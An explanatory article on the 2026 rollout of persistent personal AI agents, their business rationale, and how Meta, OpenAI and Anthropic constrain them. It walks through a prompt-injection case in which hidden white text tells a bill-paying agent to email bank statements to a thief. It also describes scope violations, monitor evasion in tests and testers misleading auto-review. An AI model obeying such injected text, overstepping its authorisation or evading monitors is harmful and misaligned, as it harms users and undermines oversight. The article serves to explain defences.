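# The rollout of AI agents by large technology companies and the calls for caution

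## What is an AI agent, and what does it need to do its work?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that uses tools to take actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. It can open web pages, send email, edit files and spend money on someone's behalf. Programmers and businesses already had such agents by 2025. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI brought them to a wider public with products named Muse and dots, which keep working after the user closes the app. Security agencies, researchers, privacy groups, banks and some company staff say the rollout is moving faster than the protections. The companies answer that security comes first and that their safeguards justify release.

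Much of the disagreement is about access. An agent needs access to a person's email, accounts and money to do much for them, but with that access it can also do a good deal of harm.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question with text, and if the text is wrong, it usually does no harm until a person acts on it. An agent can do harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, draws this contrast.

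Definitions of "agent" vary. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. OpenAI's press pack for its October 2025 developer conference described an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison (2025) complained was much vaguer. Staufer and colleagues use four tests instead of a single definition. To be included in their index, a system must be able to make consequential decisions without constant input from the user, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, at least three uses of a tool in a row without step-by-step instructions), change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across different kinds of task.

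Some agents run once, doing what a person asks and then stopping. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave the example of planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. A persistent agent keeps running between conversations and can start work unasked. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a case in between, in which the software repeats tasks on a schedule or starts them when some event occurs. The difference matters because a run-once agent has a natural stopping point, such as when it has paid a water bill, while a persistent agent often has none, for example when it is asked to handle all of a household's bills.

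### The parts

An AI agent's language model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. Software called the harness carries out those requests. The harness is everything around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Willison describes a loop in which the model requests an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes back into the model, until a stopping condition is met. According to documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts software for developers, a harness usually also assembles the text the model receives at each turn and handles any approvals.

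Different harnesses can use the same model. For example, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can use GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots uses. In the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards), OpenAI says that it wrote separate rules for dots about when to stop and ask, and that the dots harness gives those rules higher priority than the Codex harness gives its own. Safety results for a model alone therefore give only partial information about a product that uses it.

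Connectors let an agent read or act in another service, such as an email account or a bank. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting tools to agents. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support it. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to those services. Memory is what the harness saves from earlier work and later gives back to the model.

"Permission" can mean either what the agent is technically able to do or what the user meant to allow. For example, a connector may let the agent read mail but not send it, a choice Meta offers users, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026). A harness can enforce technical limits like this exactly, but it cannot reliably determine what the user meant to allow.

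### Paying a bill, step by step

Suppose a household gives a persistent agent access to its email, logins and a payment card, and tells it to handle the bills. One morning, the following happens.

1. The agent reads the new messages in the inbox and finds a renewal notice for the home insurance, $1,140, due in ten days. Here it needs private data, and a lot of it, because nobody can know in advance which message will contain a bill.
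2. It plans. It looks through its memory and the older mail, finds that the household paid $1,060 to the same insurer last year, and works out the remaining steps: log in, compare the amounts, pay, file the receipt.
3. It opens the insurer's website in a browser and logs in. This step needs a stored login.
4. It checks the amount on the website against the email. If they differ, it goes back to planning.
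5. It pays. Now it needs the power to spend. Depending on its rules, it may stop here and ask the household first.
6. It looks for a confirmation, saves the receipt, makes a note for next year and goes back to watching the inbox.

After every step, the harness adds the result to the text that the model works from. By the time of the payment, that text contains the developer's rules, the email from the insurer, several older emails, the contents of a website and the household's original three-word instruction, which is the only part the household wrote.

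### Prompt injection

Suppose a thief sent one of the morning's other messages, disguised as a notice from the water company. Below the visible text, the thief has added a note in white letters on a white background. The note says that the household wants the agent to send its last three bank statements to a certain address and then delete the message. Nobody in the household sees the note, but the agent reads it along with everything else and may follow it.

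This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent obeys the attacker. Willison coined the term in 2022. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its makers forbid. In the bills case, the user who gave the agent its job is the victim.

A model can obey instructions in an email because the harness turns the user's instruction and the email into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the same layers of the model handle all of it. As a result, according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the model has no hard internal boundary between instructions and data. Harnesses label some text as the user's and some as a tool's output, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models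 judge where text comes from more by its style than by its label. The model therefore represents an email written like a user's command much as it would represent a real one.

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database never runs that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix does not work for AI agents. English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a program tell commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

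In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The thief, who has no login to the household's email, tricks the agent, which has one. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C thinks there is a good chance that they will never fully repair this one, and he tells organisations to plan for the remaining risk.

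*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot prevent every prompt injection if its instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. First, the model cannot reliably recover from the shared representation where a piece of text came from. Second, untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next. Third, finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of wording an instruction.

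That result concerns what can be guaranteed, and it leaves open how often attacks work. Defences can make it rare for an agent to follow malicious instructions in an email it receives. It is less clear how reassuring that is, since a thief can send the same email to a million agents at almost no cost.

### Why the useful access is the dangerous access

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out when an injection turns into theft. An agent is exposed if it has all three of these:

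- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- some way of sending data out.

The bills agent meets all of these conditions. The inbox alone meets the first two, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Stolen data can leave by email, or when the agent loads an image from a web address that contains the data. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is missing, so Willison advises users to avoid combining all of them.

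Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on this a few months later. It calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, which matters for the bills agent because a false invoice could lead it to pay the wrong account without any data being stolen.

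For the household agent, each way of following the rule has a drawback. The agent could read mail only from senders it already trusts, but it would miss the first bill from a new electricity supplier. It could work without access to the inbox and the accounts, but then it couldn't pay the bills. Or it could prepare each payment and leave the final approval to a person, who would have to be available. Meta accepts that some tasks need all three properties and says that the agent should then work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. It also concedes that the rule is a poor fit for a background process in which asking a human is "disruptive or ineffective", a description that fits persistent agents.

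### Scope violation

An agent can also act against the household's wishes when no thief is involved. Suppose the insurer's website offers a one-year contract for $1,140 or a three-year contract for $1,020 a year. The agent has a general instruction to handle the bills, so it signs the three-year contract because it is cheaper per year. The agent's technical permissions allow this, but the household is planning to move in the spring and would have said no.

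This is a scope violation, an action that goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not an attacker is involved. OpenAI's tests for dots include cases similar to the insurance one. One category covers spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval, and another, "ambiguous authorization", covers misreading whether the user has allowed something.

Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data, and so resist injection, would still have to work out what "handle our bills" includes. Meta says its Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The agent also needs to recognise when to hand a decision back. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and concluded that they could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners.

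Andrew Grush (2026) argues in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse* that a chatbot usually makes a single error, while an agent bases its next steps on its mistake, making the result harder to undo. After signing the wrong contract, for example, an agent may cancel the old policy and set up the monthly payments.

Persistence makes both failures more likely. OpenAI ran additional injection tests on dots because an agent that works unprompted will come across more new emails and other outside content. OpenAI also notes that a task's scope or permission may change during the work. For example, if the household says "just pay the plumber" in June and a second plumber's invoice arrives in October for work that nobody remembers ordering, the agent could take the June message, still in its memory, as permission to pay.

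### Levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how much it does before it involves anyone. The usual scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, defined by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the bills.

| Level | The user's role | What happens to the insurance bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The household pays it; the agent summarises the notice on request |
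| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the household can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and pays, but asks for preferences on the way, such as one year or three |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only if it gets stuck or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; the household can read the log or switch the agent off |

Staufer and colleagues used this scale for their index. They put ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, since these do one batch of actions and then wait for the next message, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at low levels while staff set them up and then run at levels 3 to 5, often triggered by an incoming email with no human involved. One product can cover most of the range. ChatGPT Agent could answer a question at level 1 and act on websites at level 4 from the same chat window,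 and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not anticipate which request will set off a real action.

(Other scales give other answers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it reserves the top level for a system that can do all tasks without oversight. Level 5 in the table requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand.)

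The index stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover Muse and dots, which came later. Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, which would put it at about level 4 for that kind of work.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a very capable model to ask before each action, or let a weak one run all day unsupervised. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs constantly in the background is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. The bills agent can do many things with little supervision. Neither that range nor that freedom from supervision follows automatically from a better model, so a company that releases such an agent has chosen both.

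Level 4 looks like a sensible compromise, but Feng and colleagues list what can go wrong with it. The agent stores credentials, which makes it worth attacking. Users who get many approval requests may stop reading them and approve everything. The agent also has to know which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If it classifies the three-year contract as a routine renewal, it won't ask the household to approve it.

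## Which agents have the companies released, and why so quickly?

Four American companies launched personal agents between August and late October 2026: SpaceX's Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. The last three came out about three weeks apart. SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI have all said that their agents are expensive to run, but these companies also have reasons to hurry. They have already committed enormous sums to computing, and the company whose assistant ends up with access to a person's accounts could earn a lot of money.

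### Before the autumn of 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic let developers try a version of its model Claude that could look at a computer screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser on behalf of subscribers paying $200 a month, and replaced it that July with ChatGPT agent. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Chinese developers also released agents, including Manus and ByteDance's Agent TARS. Nearly all of the 30 ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a weakness in one of those models could affect many of them at once.

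OpenClaw followed in early 2026. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. No large company launched it, but it gave many people their first look at an agent that runs continuously. Staufer and colleagues write that OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, arguably raised both attention and concern to new levels. When OpenAI launched dots, Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, explained them by referring to OpenClaw, Grok Bot and Muse.

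Google already had an agent called Gemini Spark. Grush describes it as mostly tied to Google's own services and similar tools, with less control over a user's other apps than Muse has. That is still a lot of access to someone who keeps their mail, calendar and documents with Google. Smaller firms were trying the same idea. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, mentions Town, which takes work tasks by message, and Instinct, which takes personal ones.

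### The autumn launches

SpaceX launched Grok Bot in August. It browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and it is free to use. Grush points out that Muse needs access to a person's email, financial details, and many of their private and business accounts to do its work. Each user also gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is always available in Meta's cloud.

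OpenAI unveiled agents called dots on 29 September at DevDay, its annual developer conference. OpenAI gives each dot a browser and a separate computer in the cloud, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Users can also give a dot access to their own laptop. OpenAI said that one early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Platformer's Casey Newton also tried a dot, which turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. It also helped fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

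At first, OpenAI offered dots to customers on its ChatGPT Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and its Business Premium plan. Large organisations could try them if an administrator switched them on. The launch came a day after OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in tests. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October. It handles a person's inbox, calendar and follow-ups and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, "messages you when something needs you." Anthropic limited access much more tightly, releasing Duet as a research preview. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* that even paying subscribers in the US had to join a waitlist.

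On 2 December, 64 days after the first launch, OpenAI opened dots to everyone on the $20 Plus plan and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It had tested them with some Plus subscribers in November. The Free and Go plans still don't include a dot, and users must be at least 18, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

The December release also lets dots log in to websites, with the user's approval, using passwords stored in ChatGPT or in the password manager 1Password. In the US, dots can now make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet if the user approves each one. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses.

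OpenAI presents dots' ability to act without being asked as their main attraction. In one example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot reads the shop's price-match policy and, if the user approves, starts a refund request. To do that, it needs information about what the user bought and for how much, and it has to keep checking the price after the user has stopped thinking about the television.

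| Agent | Who can use it | Price to the user | What it may access | What it does unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta, 8 September) | People in the US and Canada, as of October | Free | Email, personal and business accounts, financial details, Meta's own apps | Works in the background around the clock |
| dots (OpenAI, 29 September) | Adults on Plus and higher plans, in supported regions worldwide | From $20 a month | Over 4,000 apps, websites that need a login, the user's laptop if the user allows it | Looks for problems and savings, does research, proposes actions |
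| Claude Duet (Anthropic, 21 October) | US subscribers from a waitlist | A paid Claude subscription | Inbox, calendar | Messages the user when something needs attention |

Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If other large retailers do the same, personal agents will be less useful than they appeared in launch demonstrations.

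### What 10 million accounts means

On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That was 43 days after launch, an average of about 230,000 new accounts a day. Some coverage described the account holders as users, as in the headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

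The number of accounts is a weak measure of use. Muse is free, Zuckerberg promoted it heavily, and an average of 3.64 billion people a day use at least one of Meta's other apps. Someone who signed up and never came back counts the same as someone whose Muse reads every email and pays bills. The figure does not show how many people return each week, how many have connected an inbox or a payment card, or how often Muse acts without being asked. Those numbers would also be a better guide to risk, because risk depends on how much access an agent has.

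Zuckerberg said demand was high enough that he had to get Stripe, a payments company, to raise credit limits, which suggests that at least some people were letting Muse buy things.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, double the number in September. This figure is smaller than Meta's but more informative, because it counts only people who have paid and have used the product recently. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that Muse is twelve times as popular as Grok Bot.

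### Agents for businesses

Businesses were buying agents before households were. Of the 30 products in the index, 13 are workflow agents for businesses, the largest of its three groups. They include Microsoft's Copilot Studio and a product from ServiceNow. A company's staff use these tools to set up an agent for a repeated process, such as sorting support requests, and the agent then runs whenever a new case comes in.

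OpenAI added workspace agents in spring 2026. Teams build and share them for jobs such as writing reports or following up with customers, and they keep running in the cloud after staff go home. Windows Report's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT workspace agents in preview, free until May 6* lists business, education and teacher plans among those included. Dots are also free for large organisations on the Enterprise plan through 13 January 2027, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026). In September an administrator had to turn dots on for an Enterprise customer, but since December they have been on by default. Some firms will therefore have agents at work that nobody there specifically decided to adopt, and usage figures from this period will overstate deliberate adoption.

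It is harder to say how many companies have got past trials. The best-known figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025. Respondents at 62% of them said they were at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from one team's pilot to a system that runs across the company. Only 23% had moved beyond experiments and were expanding their use of agents, often in just one or two departments, while the other 39% were still experimenting. McKinsey also estimated that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion a year to the US economy by 2030. Staufer and colleagues cite both the 62% figure and this estimate, but warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. That warning seems right for McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI.

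In June 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls. That deadline is still a year away. Checking the forecast properly would require a count of the projects that firms started and then dropped, which the companies selling agents have little reason to publish.

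Events since then partly support both sides. Shotwell called businesses "the fastest-growing category" of Grok Bot customers, and said they use it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. She was speaking to investors as the seller, but paid weekly use would not have doubled in a month if most customers were giving up. Still, Gartner was right to worry about costs. SpaceX says serving Grok Bot has cost too much for the revenue it brings in, so some business customers have been paying a price that may not last. A project that makes sense at today's price might not make sense after a large increase. Costs may also fall fast enough that no increase is needed, and OpenAI says its own already have.

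### Why release something that costs so much to run?

Every step an agent takes uses computing power, and a persistent agent keeps using it while the customer is asleep. If customers pay a flat monthly fee, those who use their agents most can therefore be the least profitable.

SpaceX had this problem within about two months. When a customer complained that his Grok Bot allowance had run out four days early, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the cost of serving the product had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue." *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters in November that dots were "on the compute heavy side." Zuckerberg said Muse was costly too and that Meta expected to make its computing ten times more efficient within a year.

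OpenAI first tried charging heavy users more. On the day it launched dots, it added a $500 monthly plan above its $100 and $200 ones and said it would halve the usage allowance on the $200 plan from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Customers objected, and rationing is hard to sustain when they can switch to a rival. On 30 October, OpenAI instead doubled the allowances on all three plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

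Cheaper models helped more. In November, OpenAI began sending some of the dots' tasks to smaller models instead of running everything on GPT-6 Astra. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The price of the cheapest plan with a dot fell from $100 to $20, a fifth of the earlier price. The two drops match only roughly, because a subscription covers much more than a dot and the saving applies only to work that Sol does.

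According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company started with Pro subscribers because dots needed a lot of computing and because a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI also said that working with Pro users had helped it make dots more reliable. But Fry had said in November that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency, and when that release came a month later, OpenAI said efficiency had made it possible. The timing seems to have depended on cost. If so, the cheaper agents become, the less time companies will have to learn from a small group of users before everyone else gets access.

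### The bills for computing

The companies have committed so much money to computing that they need large new sources of revenue. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase agreements in an amendment to its stock-market filing, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The filing also lists failure to secure even more computing as a major risk to the business. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its AI division's revenue of $7.56 billion.

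OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to press reports that Forlini cites. Closing that gap would take about 188 million extra subscribers at $20 a month, even if serving them cost nothing. Investors have become less willing to cover it. One recent funding round raised $11 billion of a planned $30 billion, and OpenAI has since been struggling to reach a reduced target of $20 billion. A product that gets people to start paying, or to move from a $20 plan to a $100 one, is therefore worth a lot to OpenAI.

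Meta is under less pressure. It made $9.86 billion in profit in the third quarter, even after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, so it can afford to give Muse away for a while. It has still taken a large gamble. In an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models the money would pay for.

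SpaceX also rents out its computing, and much of its AI division's growth came from leasing data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk said he aims to split the capacity evenly between customers and SpaceX's own products, but he also thinks Grok Bot may end up using most of it. In that case, SpaceX would be giving up rent to run a product that Musk says has cost too much, which makes sense only if he expects personal agents to be worth far more later.

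### Holding the accounts

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Those apps make money mostly from ads, which try to influence what people buy. An agent with a payment card can make the purchase itself, so the company that runs it can charge for the sale.

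An agent can also become hard to replace. After a year with the household from the previous section, it would have the logins for the insurer and the electricity company, the name of the plumber the family trusts, and a record that they want to move in the spring. A rival's agent would start with none of that, and the family would have to reconnect every account, so even a better product might not be worth the trouble. OpenAI now has a place in ChatGPT to store passwords and another for payments. Both are useful, but customers would have to move what they keep there in order to leave. The lock-in isn't complete, because customers can keep their passwords in 1Password instead, and Anthropic offers a way to import memory from other assistants into Claude.

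This gives companies a reason to reach people early, even at a loss. It may also help explain Amazon's resistance. Amazon's stated complaint is about identification, but a shopper who sends an agent to the site doesn't browse, so they may never see the products Amazon wants to show them.

Competition probably also affected the timing. Dots came 21 days after Muse, and Claude Duet came 22 days after dots, on the same day Zuckerberg announced the 10 million accounts. Forlini wrote that Muse's success had convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step. Updates to the underlying models also came close together. In the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

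Still, three weeks is too short to build a product like dots, so OpenAI must have been working on it well before Muse came out. The same is true of Anthropic and Duet. A rival's launch is more likely to affect when a company releases its agent, how many people get it and how much access the agent has on the first day. Companies keep some choice over those things. Anthropic faced the same rivals as OpenAI and also had enormous computing commitments, but it started with a waitlist.

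## How do companies limit what an agent can do, and what is left to the user?

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all put several protections around their agents, and all say these will sometimes fail. Some protections make a harmful action less likely and others only limit the damage, but the most dependable ones are mostly of the second kind. Users still have to choose what to connect to the agent, write any extra rules and approve the riskier actions. Experiments with programmers suggest that people judge approval requests poorly once they become routine.

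The thief's email from the household example is a useful test of the limits companies put on agents. It contains a hidden instruction to send three bank statements to a stranger. The theft works only if the agent reads the instruction, obeys it and succeeds in sending an email.

### Muse

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president in Meta's AI division, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's staff had been giving early versions access to their inboxes and calendars since the start of the year, which "didn't always work out as planned". Meta trained the model to watch for prompt injection, but Sheasha expects Muse to keep making mistakes. The surrounding system is meant to make them rarer and less harmful.

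The thief's email arrives on the household's own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. This machine stores the household's Muse data and the logins for every service it has connected. Other users have separate machines, so an attacker who took over this one would not automatically get their data, but the household's data is all in one place. According to Sheasha, Muse also sends limited data out of the machine to run the model and to report technical information to Meta.

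Within the machine, Meta separates the agent from the services that enforce its limits. The harness, the user's files and the programs Muse runs are in an isolated cell, a kind of sandbox (a computing environment that limits what an agent can reach). Having full administrator rights inside the cell doesn't give the agent those rights over the rest of the machine. The cell has its own file system and network connection, and Meta blocks some low-level operations that a program could use to interfere with other programs. Muse writes its own tools and can edit itself, so Meta can't check in advance everything that will run in the cell.

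Separate models called classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, check what goes into the main model and what comes out. They run outside the cell, where the agent can't tamper with them. They may stop the theft by spotting the hidden note on its way in, or the request to email the statements on its way out.

If they miss both, the harness then has to send the email. Services outside the cell hold the household's real password, so a thief who controls the agent can't copy it and log in later from another computer. But the thief can still make Muse send the wrong message, because the household connected its email for Muse to use.

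The email then reaches the Sentinel, a checkpoint that all of Muse's contact with the outside world passes through and that Sheasha says the agent can't override. A single checkpoint is important because Muse can write its own connectors. Meta worked with other companies on the connectors it built itself, but it can't do that for one Muse has just written. Muse also asks its user before it sends an email, so the household should get a chance to refuse. The theft fails if either the software or the household can distinguish this email from ordinary ones.

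Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses. On launch day it opened its previously private bug bounty to everyone. It offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that works against one user. Meta presumably doesn't expect to pay those sums very often. But a hundred payments of $130,000 would total $13 million, or about 0.13% of Meta's profit in the third quarter, so the offer is only weak evidence that Meta is confident in its defenses. A criminal with a working attack could also try it on many accounts instead of reporting it.

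### Dots

A dot has its own cloud computer and browser too. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists secure sign-ins, rules for taking action and a separate check before a dot acts.

The main rules are in OpenAI's separate confirmation policy, which sets out when a dot must stop and ask. It also restricts dots' dealings with outside agents unless the user has explicitly asked for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it as an adversary would, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and repeated some of the tests, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

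The policy should make a dot stop before it emails anyone's bank statements. But the policy is a set of instructions to the model, and the same model has just read the thief's note. A note that misleads the model about what the household wants may also mislead it about whether it needs permission.

This is why OpenAI adds auto-review, in which a second model approves or blocks the proposed action. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain how it works in Codex:

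1. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands.
2. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, it has to request permission.
3. A separate agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences.
4. If this reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If it refuses, it gives Codex a reason, and Codex looks for a safer way to do the job.
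5. After repeated refusals, the system stops the work.

The main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may learn to treat asking for permission as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should happen.

For dots, OpenAI added instructions to the reviewer and tested it on six kinds of problem: unapproved spending, ambiguous authorisation, disclosure of private data, destructive actions, misuse of access and unauthorised messages. Sending the bank statements is plainly a disclosure of private data. The three-year insurance contract is harder to judge, since the household did tell its agent to handle the bills. OpenAI found the reviewer slightly weaker when authorisation was ambiguous.

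Auto-review also leaves some actions unchecked by design. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it evaluates only an agent's requests to cross a boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from Codex in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. That is reasonable for a programmer, whose agent spends most of its time editing files that are easy to restore. Nearly all of a household agent's important actions, such as making payments and sending email, affect the outside world, so the reviewer would have to check a larger share of its actions and would have more chances to be wrong.

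Finally, OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring, which checks an agent's work for signs that it is acting against its instructions. The monitor assigns each problem a priority and alerts the security team to those with the highest. In OpenAI's tests, the model had some success at avoiding that top rating. Even a quick alert can't recover bank statements that a thief already has, but it may help OpenAI stop the same attack on other households.

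### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic built a system called auto mode, first for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. A probe scans what the agent's tools return, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A classifier then reviews any proposed action that could do real harm. Reading a file or editing one inside the project doesn't need the classifier's approval.

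The classifier gets only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes everything else the agent has read, so that a hidden instruction in that material can't influence the classifier directly.

In the household example, this design would work well against the thief. The classifier would receive the instruction "handle our bills" and a request to send bank statements to a strange address, and it could detect the mismatch without the thief's note. With the insurance contract, it would receive the same instruction and an agreement with the family's own insurer, which would look fine.

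Anthropic found the same difficulty in real programming work. In most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

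Blocking more dangerous actions also means blocking more harmless ones. The classifier's fast first stage errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions, which would soon frustrate users. A slower second stage rechecks flagged actions and cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human. If no human is available, it shuts the agent down.

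Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

### Preventing harm and limiting it

The table shows what each protection could do about the stolen bank statements.

| Protection | Product | What it does here | Main effect |
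|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Muse, dots | Makes the model less likely to obey the note | Less chance of harm |
| Scanning what the agent reads | Muse, Claude Code | May spot the note | Less chance of harm |
| Confirmation policy | dots | Tells the agent to stop and ask | Less chance of harm |
| Review by a separate model | dots, Claude Code | May block the email | Less chance of harm |
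| Sentinel | Muse | Gives Meta a last point of control before the email leaves | Less chance of harm |
| Separate computer | Muse, dots | Keeps other households' data out of reach | Less damage |
| Isolated cell | Muse | Keeps the agent away from the safety services | Less damage |
| Hidden credentials | Muse | Keep the thief from taking the password too | Less damage |
| Misalignment monitoring | dots | Alerts staff, perhaps after the email has gone | Mostly less damage |

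Engineers have decades of experience with separate machines and restricted accounts. These barriers can have bugs, but they don't depend on how an English sentence is interpreted. Most of the protections that could prevent the theft do, because they are models judging text. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees, and they report that testers misled auto-review into approving commands.

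Isolating the computer that an agent runs on can protect everything the household hasn't connected to the agent, but not an email account the household has told it to use. This limit is a particular problem for personal agents.

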